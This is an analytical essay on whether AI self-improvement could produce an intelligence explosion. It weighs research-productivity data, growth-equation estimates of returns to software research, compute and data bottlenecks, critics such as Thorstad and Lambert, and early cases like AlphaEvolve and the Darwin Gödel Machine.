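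Slate Star Codex accepts that research productivity has fallen and argues that people should have expected it. If growth had kept pace with the 25-fold rise in researchers, the economy would now be growing by 50 per cent a year instead of 2. The easy discoveries come first. In the 1670s, a man found phosphorus in his own urine, but discovering element 117 took facilities in Tennessee and Russia and a team of theorists around the world.

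### Whether papers have become less disruptive

In 2023 Michael Park and colleagues reported another kind of decline. According to *Below the Surface* (2026), the average disruptiveness of papers had fallen by about 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010, and that of patents by about 80 per cent between 1980 and 2010. Park's team measured disruptiveness with the CD index, which is based on whether later authors who cite a paper also cite the older works in its reference list. If they do, the paper has built on those works, and if they cite none of them, it has apparently replaced them.

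Suppose six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its references, and two cite only its references. The index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. It can range from −1 to 1.

A paper with an empty reference list scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because nobody can cite references that it doesn't have. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) argues that such papers and patents have become rarer and that this drives the fall in the average score. If the true score is always 0.02, but 10 per cent of old papers and 2 per cent of new ones have no references in the database, the average falls by two thirds, from 0.118 to 0.040, without any change in science.

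Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, answer that their critics' database contains far too many works of this kind, and that the critics were wrong to exclude every work with a score of 1. They still find a decline when they use the critics' statistical model, when they use measures that other people developed, and when they compare the results with randomly rewired citation networks. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) lists other studies that agree, including Deng and colleagues' study of 90 million papers. But Deng and colleagues also found that the share of "persistently disruptive" papers is rising. Some decline seems likely, but its size is disputed.

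Even a fall of 90 per cent would not mean that science has slowed down, because the figure is an average per paper, and the total is unchanged if ten times as many papers appear. Chollet has a similar view of his own field, deep learning. He thinks that the significance of each paper is decreasing while the number of papers grows exponentially, so their total significance rises roughly in a straight line.

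### World output as a counterexample

In his 2017 essay, Chollet wrote that no complex real-world system can be modelled by a quantity that keeps multiplying itself by a constant factor greater than 1. Yudkowsky replied with a different measure of progress, world economic output, and said that a glance at it refutes this claim. He added that the economy's inputs must have kept up, or people must have found ways around the ones that didn't, since a lack of wheat did not end growth in 1200.

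Crivello makes the same point about population, and then about output per head over the past 500 years to show that more people are not the whole explanation. By Robin Hanson's estimates, economic growth over longer periods was faster than exponential, because the economy's doubling time became much shorter with farming and again with industry.

Crivello also compresses the history of the universe into one calendar year. Life on Earth appears in September, agriculture 28 seconds before midnight on New Year's Eve, and the industrial revolution in the last 570 milliseconds. This timeline is weaker evidence than output, because people remember more milestones from the recent past and care more about those that led to themselves. A list like this would probably be crowded towards the end even if nothing had accelerated.

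World output and the number of transistors on a chip have both grown exponentially, which refutes the claim that no real system does, but the growth in output does not refute Chollet's claim about science. Bloom and colleagues found that an economy can grow exponentially because the number of researchers does. Output also depends on machinery, raw materials and the number of workers, so it is at best an indirect measure of problem-solving ability. Its growth also stopped accelerating some time ago, slowing from about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 3 per cent a year in the 2010s.

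Boaz Barak thinks science is accelerating, based on a mechanism rather than a statistic: people use scientific progress to make more of it. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build better computers. Chollet agrees that this happens and uses nearly the same examples. They disagree about whether this help outweighs the growing difficulty of research, and examples of useful tools don't show which is greater.

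Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that modern science has progressed linearly, though he finds "linear" an odd description of the past 10,000 years. He blames human bureaucracies for the lack of acceleration and would not expect a single unified agent to have that problem. Slate Star Codex gives a reason to doubt this explanation. Productivity has fallen in nearly every field where people can measure it, and if institutions were to blame, they would have to have got steadily worse in all of them. Yudkowsky also allows that physics may be running out of discoveries, which is closer to Chollet's view.

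### Two scales for AI progress

The same problem of scale affects measures of AI capability. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On any one test, each extra point multiplies a system's odds of success by the same factor, so the index works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks a system can complete. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks at which the system succeeds half the time.

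OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra* put them at 125.8 and 150 points on its index, a gain of 24. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the time horizon rises 61-fold, from 3.5 minutes to 214, which is almost six doublings. (METR later cut its values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which would still leave about a fiftyfold rise.) Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about four points on the index, so linear growth in the index can describe the same progress as exponential growth in the horizon.

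If this relationship held, another 24 points would raise the horizon from 214 minutes to about 218 hours, or more than five working weeks. The index would have gained the same number of points as before, but an employer would notice a great difference between an assistant who can work alone for half a day and one who can do so for five weeks. It is unknown whether the relationship would hold, and METR regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks.

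The pace of AI progress roughly doubled on both Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon, so this conclusion doesn't depend much on the scale. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. In METR's January table, the horizon doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. But the index has not kept accelerating. It has risen a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, according to an Epoch AI data insight from September 2026. Companies also spent far more on computing in these years, so we can't tell from either record how much of the increase came from AI systems that helped to build better ones.

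Good's argument depends on how much a better system adds to AI research, which Yudkowsky calls the returns on "cognitive reinvestment". A capability index can rise in a straight line even while each new system shortens the next round of research by more than the last one did. Time horizons can also double every few months just because companies keep buying more chips, even if the systems contribute nothing to the research. Researchers can get closer to measuring these returns by comparing how fast AI companies work with and without their own systems.

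Progress also has to be measured against calendar time. Choosing a different scale for progress does not change when machines can do everything an AI research team does, or how soon afterwards they can do ten times as much. The linear progress Chollet describes could therefore still be an explosion if each equal step in "significance" had much larger practical consequences than the last.

### Researchers who can be copied

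Human science is a questionable model for AI because its output does little to increase the number of scientists. A discovery in physics may make the world richer, and a richer world can pay for more physicists, but each of them still takes more than twenty years to grow up and train. The number of researchers has grown because societies decided to educate and employ more of them. If an AI system could do research, a company could add researchers by running more copies, and better chips or more efficient software would let it run more copies on the same budget.

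In the table above, research productivity for chips halves each time the number of transistors has doubled five times. If machines did all the research on chips, and their number rose in proportion to the number of transistors, five doublings would produce 32 times as many researchers, each half as productive, so research would go 16 times as fast. With human researchers, the same fall in productivity means that it takes ever more people to keep the rate of doubling constant.

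The example shows that falling research productivity is compatible with accelerating progress, but it is not a forecast. Chip research also needs factories, materials and laboratory time, which do not multiply when transistors do, and a loop accelerates only if its inputs together grow faster than the difficulty of the research. Bloom and colleagues measured how quickly ideas get harder to find when the researchers come from outside the loop. Chollet must also assume that the supply of researchers will not grow with progress, but it might if the researchers are machines.

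A 2018 Slate Star Codex post discussed a related objection from someone at a conference, that science must stagnate because the number of researchers cannot keep growing exponentially once everybody is a researcher. The post replied that, according to a survey of AI researchers, AI systems might start doing science in about thirty years, so the human population need not limit the number of researchers.

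Two of Chollet's frictions, the long training of newcomers and the effort of communication, apply less to machines because they come largely from human limits that copies of a model avoid or reduce. For people, communication takes more effort as teams grow. Ernest Rutherford announced the atomic nucleus in a 1911 paper he wrote alone, while the two 2012 papers on the Higgs particle had roughly a thousand authors each, an example UnHerd takes from Collison and Nielsen's article. A group of a thousand contains 499,500 pairs of people who might need to talk to each other.

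The other frictions come from the problems themselves, and copying researchers doesn't remove them. If the easy improvements to AI are nearly used up, a million copies will run out of them just as people would have, only sooner.

Part of the measured decline may also come from the way human science expands. Participants at the conference suggested that the best researchers were always going to enter their field, so expansion adds mostly less able people. Slate Star Codex argues that this cannot explain the whole decline, since a larger population should also contain more geniuses. To the extent that the explanation is true, it would not apply to copies of a good researcher, because the thousandth copy is as able as the first.

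When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, Chollet told an interviewer, in Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, that AI models contain more knowledge than a person but are very bad at recombining it to understand something new. He said they needed to build models of cause and effect and to keep learning as they go. Unlike the environmental limits in his 2017 essay, these are faults in the design of the "brain", and developers may be able to correct them.

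Chollet also said in advance that a near-perfect score would be a step in the right direction but "you cannot say this is human level", because a player of the games has to learn for five or ten minutes, while a person learns continually for decades. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score with the more generous of the two harnesses. By Chollet's standard, a machine scientist would have to keep learning through years of work on problems nobody has solved.

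## When diminishing returns and bottlenecks stop a feedback loop

Chollet's "exponential friction" slows every feedback loop, but it prevents acceleration only if research gets harder faster than the supply of research grows. An equation that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 for whole economies makes this exact. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how many copies of an AI researcher a given set of chips can run, and let *R* be the amount of research going on. Then

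growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here *c* is a constant. The exponent λ allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if λ is ½, it raises the rate by only 41 per cent. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate a team of fixed size achieves halves each time *A* doubles.

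When machines do all the research and the number of chips stays the same, *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises over time only if r = λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio is the returns to research, the number of times the level of software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Suppose that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year:

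| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | 2 times | the same | 0.71 times |
| Years until software is 32 times as good | 31 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Years until it is 1,024 times as good | 1,023 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Years until it is about a million times as good | over a million | 20 | 3.4 |

With r = 0.5, every machine helps to build a better one and the improvement never ends, but the tenth doubling alone takes 512 years. With r = 2, all the doublings together take about 3.4 years.

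Ideas get harder to find in all three columns, but progress slows only in the first. In the rounded figures for computer chips, where research productivity halves every five doublings, β is 0.2 and r is 5. The condition r > 1 is equivalent to *p* > 1 in the growth equation dI/dt = k·I^p, since *p* equals 1 + λ − β in this model.

### Estimates of r for AI software

A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better software alone, without new chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) argues from historical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. The returns to software research can be measured by r, which is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input when both rates are steady.

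In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research input. Their central estimates are all above 1, but the ranges are wide and include values below 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9.

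Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of input, based on OpenAI's growth after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The company's computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training software improved about threefold. If computing counts for two thirds of the input and staff for one third, r comes to about 0.96. So changing the input measure alone can move the estimate across the threshold.

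Both measures leave out research that spills over from elsewhere. For example, language models use "residual connections", which owe much to research in computer vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies, so including it would reduce the growth of the input and raise r. For output, Ho and Whitfill have only an average rate of improvement and must assume that it was constant.

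Small differences in r greatly affect how much progress speeds up as software improves. If λ is 1, software must improve 100-fold for progress to become ten times as fast when r is 2, and a millionfold when r is 1.2. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, assume that software can become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before it reaches its limits. At the lower of these limits, with r at 1.2, software would stop improving just as progress became ten times as fast as at the start.

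Chan and colleagues calculate that at the central values of r, and with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. In Jones's equation, with λ = 1 and software starting from a threefold gain a year, the tenfold increase takes 1.7 years at r = 1.9 and 4.9 years at r = 1.2, so Chan and colleagues' figure is close to the fast end of this range. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper, but so did employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have an interest in how people see their technology.

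The equation may also fail during an explosion. It describes economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but forecasters apply it to a workforce that could grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. It puts no limit on how much researchers can do in parallel, which implies that an unlimited number of them would make unlimited progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill object that experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. They add that the equation counts researchers but ignores how clever they are. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's weak language model of 2019, would arguably achieve little, they note. Greater intelligence might raise the returns well above these estimates, but intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower them.

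### How long each round takes

In the column for r = 2, software reaches every level within 3.4 years because the equation treats improvement as continuous. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an August 2026 paper, the philosopher Toby Ord proves that when improvement arrives in rounds, the level reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if it grows without limit over the rounds and the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total. If the rounds stay too long for that total to be finite, even enormous gains in each round cannot make up for it.

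| Length of round number n, in years | Change in A in each round | Does A become infinite by a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| always 0.25 | any finite increase | No |
| 1/n | A is multiplied by 2^A | No, since the total time has no limit |
| 1/n^1.01 | A rises by only 1/n | Yes, after about 101 years |
| 1/2^n | A rises by 1 | Yes, after 1 year |

Generation time must therefore fall quickly towards zero, which Ord considers very unlikely in practice. The loops that could improve AI take anything from seconds to decades. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but this soon stops helping if the model stays the same. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. Training a leading model now takes three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, who have no direct evidence on how far developers can shorten this. Developers can repeatedly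 improve an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, or find more efficient training methods, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

If rounds of improvement reach some minimum length and each still improves the software by the same percentage, growth settles at a fast exponential rate. For example, if each round brings a 50 per cent gain and the rounds shrink from a year to a minimum of a month, growth climbs from 1.5-fold to about 130-fold a year while the rounds are getting shorter, then stays at that rate until the software approaches some ceiling.

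This result does not refute most versions of Good's argument, because they do not require anything to become infinite. Ord notes that even Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the word "singularity", found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Growth of 130-fold a year would be an explosion by most standards. Ord also points out that a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would fit ten years of progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers.

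His analysis makes the estimates of r less reliable as forecasts. Whether growth runs away depends on how the rate of improvement changes as software gets better, and researchers can measure this only for the levels software has already reached. An r of 1.5 today is evidence for an explosion and an r of 0.7 is evidence against one, but r may change as the software improves.

### Work that stays slow

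A round also cannot be shorter than its slowest indispensable part. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that this limits how much faster processors can speed up a program, and the same reasoning applies to research. If a share *q* of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes *s* times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1/(q + (1 − q)/s)

| Share of the work that stays slow | Rest of the work 10 times as fast | Rest of the work 1,000 times as fast | Upper limit |
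|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 2% | 8.5 | 48 | 50 |

If 30 per cent of AI research time goes to waiting for experiments, researchers who think 1,000 times as fast make progress only 3.3 times as fast. Yudkowsky's guess of a 50-fold speedup implies that only about 2 per cent of the work would stay slow, which is a strong assumption when large training runs take months.

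However, if the 2 per cent were fixed, giving today's researchers processors 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress by only 2 per cent, while Yudkowsky allowed for a factor of up to five. The law assumes that people keep dividing the work in the same way. Researchers who could think for a subjective year about each experiment would probably run fewer and better ones, and researchers with unlimited computing power would test ideas they now have to think through.

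Thorstad uses the law to argue against the intelligence explosion. In an example he takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, nine tenths of an algorithm's components can go faster and one tenth cannot, so the algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. In Jones's equation, once the research input stops growing, the growth rate falls as ideas get harder to find. A fixed share of slow work therefore eventually ends the acceleration, whatever the value of r.

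The share of research tasks that only humans can do need not stay fixed. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better AI both does more research with each chip and takes over some of those tasks. Suppose the human-only share starts at 30 per cent and falls tenfold for every hundredfold improvement in AI. After one such improvement the share is 3 per cent, and Amdahl's limit on the speed-up has risen from 3.3-fold to 33-fold. Acceleration can continue as long as the share falls fast enough. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it covers only one kind of bottleneck.

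*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how such a shortage of human labour would appear. If AI agents can help with only some parts of research, each additional chip that runs agents contributes less than the one before, because the agents have to wait for people. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will take longest to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

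### Whether labour can replace computing power

An explosion in software multiplies the number of researchers while the number of chips for their experiments hardly changes, so how far it goes depends largely on how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments per researcher. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, companies increase their computing per researcher by σ per cent.

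Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what an explosion requires in each case. In terms of r and β, their conditions are these:

| Elasticity σ | How labour and computing combine | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | More labour can make up for a lack of computing | r is greater than 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Labour alone helps, but less than both together | r times labour's share of the input is greater than 1 |
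| Below 1 | Progress stalls without more computing | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

The last condition is so demanding that, if it held, even a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find the condition fairly implausible. Even the middle case is difficult. Ho and Whitfill put computing's share of the input at about two thirds, which leaves one third for labour. This reduces estimates of r from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.63, well below the threshold.

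To find out which case applies, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their two ways of measuring computing gave opposite answers. With computing measured as a plain quantity, σ was 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace it. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

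The answers differ because chips became much cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment at the scale of the largest models became more expensive. Companies shifted their spending towards computing in both calculations. If computing got cheaper, that shift suggests they were replacing labour with it, but if it got more expensive, the shift suggests they could not do without it.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although the second estimate depends on that number. They warn that it could be badly wrong. Their two versions are more useful for showing that the result depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. If researchers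 can reliably predict from small tests what will work at full size, computing is a much weaker constraint. Chan and colleagues note that some predictions from very small models already work, but consider the question open.

Tom Davidson's 2025 post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines how far labour could go if the two inputs do need each other. Economists often describe such cases with a parameter ρ, where σ = 1/(1 − ρ). With ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. If labour and computing start with equal weight, the limit is 2 raised to the power −1/ρ:

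| ρ | σ | Greatest possible speed-up from labour alone |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 |

A modest change in σ, from 0.91 to 0.67, reduces the limit from about a thousand to 4. Epoch AI, which Davidson quotes, argued that any acceleration could last only until computing became the bottleneck. It knew of no good estimate of when that would happen.

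These limits also depend on the assumption that labour and computing are in balance today. A company with all of OpenAI's chips and one slow researcher could use the same formula with equal weights and conclude that adding researchers could never make it more than 32 times as fast. That would almost certainly be wrong, because the company has far more computing than one person can use. Computing has grown faster than staff at the real companies, so they too may be shorter of researchers than the equal weights imply. But some limit still exists if σ is below 1, and even a limit of 30 would allow many years of progress in one year before the acceleration ended.

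### Whether the data would run out

Models learn from data as well as from experiments, and people wrote most of the data that made them capable. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, September 2026), Davidson sets out the strongest data bottlenecks he could find and argues that they would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

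He does not expect the quantity of data to be a serious problem, because progress in software means getting the same abilities from less computing and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. Quality is harder, because companies now improve their data by filtering out bad text or paying experts for demonstrations, and both methods rely on skill that people already have. A machine better than any expert would have nobody to imitate, so it would have to produce better examples itself, for instance by thinking longer about each problem or by building difficult tasks with answers it can check.

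New ideas bring a further problem, which Davidson calls the paradigm tax. AI systems understand the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, because they learned from millions of explanations and programs that people wrote. When an AI system invents a successor, no such material will exist. One paper on the new design would not be enough, because today's models need many varied examples to learn a concept well. A system could therefore match human researchers when using methods it learned from them, but do worse than they would with methods it has just invented.

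Davidson's main argument is that a handicap such as the lack of human data slows every step by the same proportion. If three successive improvements would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months, and each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months instead, and progress still accelerates. He would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

This works only if the handicap stays the same size. If each new method is less familiar than the last, the handicap could grow by half at every step. The three improvements would then take 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 times as long, or 18 months each, so progress would no longer accelerate. Davidson answers that machines will also get better at learning from few examples. Humans show that this is possible, but not how quickly AI systems will find out how to do it.

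He distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained to play chess is of little use at Go, but the same learning method can master both. So AI systems could develop an efficient learning method on digital tasks and then apply it to practical work with comparatively little new data. If a thousand people recorded their work for four months, they would supply more than 300 years of experience.

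Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports several objections to this view. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, argues that much of what AI researchers know exists only in their heads or depends on studies nobody has done yet. He expects that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera, the first attempt to learn from the recordings would fail and small delays would add up to years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training tasks for AI developers, says there are too few experts to design them and that hurrying produces "slop". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field.

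These objections are weaker for AI research, which already happens mostly on computers, with the experts close at hand. Transformer describes the dispute as mostly about timing. Davidson's critics expect the necessary advances to take perhaps five or twenty years, still much slower than an explosion within months.

The most important concession in Forethought's paper is that some improvements to AI software work better, or only work, when companies use more computing power to train larger models. If software would have progressed half as fast without the growth in training runs, the estimates of r should also be halved. The central values of 1.2 to 1.9 would become 0.6 to 0.95, which is too low for acceleration. Davidson accepts that this could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion.

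### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad combines several obstacles to growth into one argument against the strong claim that machine intelligence will grow exponentially or faster until it is orders of magnitude above ours. He argues that such an unusual claim requires unusually good evidence. His example is a well-known 1960 model that fitted world population with a curve reaching infinity in 2026. The curve fitted past growth well but did not predict how long the acceleration would last. Growth has since slowed, and the population is a little over eight billion.

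Weaker claims need less evidence. Someone who predicts that AI research will go ten times as fast for two years need not show that growth will continue across many orders of magnitude. Even so, the estimates of r fall short of the excellent evidence Thorstad asks for, because the people who made them stress how poor the data are.

He also argues that ideas get harder to find, no matter who is looking. In the United States, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Even small declines compound. If research productivity falls by 5 per cent each round, after fifty rounds it is only 8 per cent of what it was at the start.

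This is correct, but it leaves out growth in the number of researchers. If the number of machine researchers also rises by 10 per cent a round, total progress per round grows by 4.5 per cent and is nine times as large after fifty rounds. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of an explosion already include diminishing returns. To reject those models, he needs evidence that r is below 1 for AI software, which examples from medicine and farming cannot provide.

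His argument from physical limits is strongest for hardware. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much power flows through them, and new factories cost billions. Such limits must end any explosion at some point, but a software explosion could begin on existing chips. Its extent would depend on how much better the software can get, and Davidson and Houlden's range for this spans ten orders of magnitude. Ord adds that growth might stop well short of any physical limit, because current neural networks may have a lower ceiling or because a system may become too complex to improve.

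Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear improvements in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware capacity, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent over that period, which he finds implausible.

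Bostrom describes the growth of intelligence as "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving a system, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. He imagines a system whose ability doubles every 18 months under constant effort, which means that recalcitrance falls in proportion as ability rises. Once the system supplies the effort itself, growth tends towards infinity. Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold rather than staying constant.

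That correction weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests. The effort needed for each additional transistor still fell enormously, so if ability is proportional to the number of transistors, Bostrom's formula still produces accelerating growth. Thorstad's conclusion depends on measuring ability on a logarithmic scale, like Elo ratings in chess. Neither scale measures how much AI research a better machine can do, which is what the feedback loop depends on. Bostrom needs evidence that machine researchers improve as fast as their hardware, and he has not provided it. But slow gains in chess ratings are not evidence that machines will contribute little to research.

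### Complexity, "thinkism" and lossy self-improvement

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, proposed a more specific cause of diminishing returns, which he called the complexity brake. He argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more, because each advance reveals further complications. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* quotes a passage that supports Allen's idea with patent data, in which the number of patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900.

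The patent figures are poor evidence that total progress is slowing, because they measure inventions per person in a growing population. Allen's idea applies more to understanding minds than to building them, since developers can train a model without understanding it in detail. Complexity can still slow developers down when a change that improves one ability damages another. This makes β larger in Jones's equation, but progress stops accelerating only if β exceeds λ.

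Kevin Kelly argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion overrate thinking. He calls their mistake "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. In his view, no mind could work out how to cure cancer or stop ageing just by reading all the published research, because the answers are not in it. Finding them requires experiments on living things, which take time.

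Amdahl's law shows how strong the argument from bottlenecks can be. If developing a drug takes ten years and eight of them are clinical trials, infinitely fast thinking makes the process only 25 per cent faster. Transformer's report finds broad agreement on this point, even from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The argument is much weaker against the loop in which AI improves AI, because many of the experiments take only minutes or hours. An explosion in machine intelligence could therefore come well before comparably fast progress in medicine.

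Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, makes the most detailed argument that friction inside AI companies limits self-improvement. He thinks recursive self-improvement requires a loop that runs without outside help, produces larger gains each time and loses no efficiency. He accepts that models are already improving the process that makes them, but he expects losses to accumulate, and calls the result "lossy self-improvement".

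One of these losses arises because agents can already reduce a model's errors on a fixed test, but a model with fewer errors is not always more useful to people. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially in gaining it without making the model worse at something else. Good researchers have to make many improvements work together. Lambert remembers similar excitement between 2017 and 2022 about software that would design neural networks automatically, but it never changed his own job.

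Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher may get a lot from three or four agents, and some can manage thirty or forty, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Because the agents are so similar, many of them will try the same things. Lambert also expects people to keep control of the largest computing budgets and to argue about how to spend them, though he considers this a minor source of delay.

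The limit on how many tasks a person can assign disappears if models learn to choose the tasks themselves. Lambert doubts that they will do this well soon, because he thinks they lack the ability to manage complexity and judge which directions are promising. His argument therefore depends on models lacking research judgement, which is needed to choose a direction but not to make code run faster. If models acquire it, two of his three frictions become much smaller.

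Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect, but this means little without a scale for measuring progress. His more specific prediction is that AI will make its developers much more productive without producing the new ideas that a fast takeoff would need. He accepts that the feedback loop exists and speeds up research, but denies that it will keep accelerating. Despite the losses in the loop, he thinks AI could soon be capable enough to replace most remote workers.

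## How much AI systems now contribute to building better ones

AI companies now use their models in AI research every day, so people no longer have to argue about the feedback loop from theory and analogy alone. But "AI that improves AI" can mean anything from an assistant that finds a fault in an engineer's code to a machine that designs its successor, and Good described only the latter. Asking who chooses the problem, who does the work and who judges the result helps distinguish these cases.

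| Contribution | Who chooses the problem | Who does the work | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | People | People, with help from AI | People |
| Improving a component | People | AI | An automatic test that people wrote |
| A whole research project | People, in outline | AI | AI along the way, people at the end |
| Designing a successor | AI | AI | AI |

The scale measures AI's autonomy rather than the size of its effect. A company could gain more from a thousand researchers with good AI assistants than from a component that AI improved without human help, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this has happened.

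### Gains in single components

Google's AlphaEvolve is the clearest case of a component gain. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *AlphaEvolve*. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts the system may change and writes a function that scores the result. Gemini models read some of the best earlier versions with their scores and suggest changes. The system runs and scores each new version, then stores the good ones for the next round.

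Google applied AlphaEvolve to the code that trains Gemini itself. It found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, which made that operation 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The two figures are consistent if the operation took up about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres that recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources on average.

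Gemini models helped to speed up the training of Gemini models, which is a real but very weak feedback loop. If every generation of models took 1 per cent off the training time of the next, it would take 69 generations to halve it. Even that assumes that the savings never run out, and there is a limit to how fast code can run. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that the feedback takes months. Still, 1 per cent is worth a lot of money to a company that spends as much on computing as Google does.

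The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to the idea of a program that rewrites itself. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are hardly ever possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system is a coding agent, meaning a language model together with the software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. It works like this:

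1. The system picks an agent from an archive, with a preference for agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. The agent looks at tasks it has failed and proposes a change to its own software.
3. It makes the change, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
5. If it still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

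After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose among them. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. Scores rose less in that version, so the better agents were apparently also better at improving agents.

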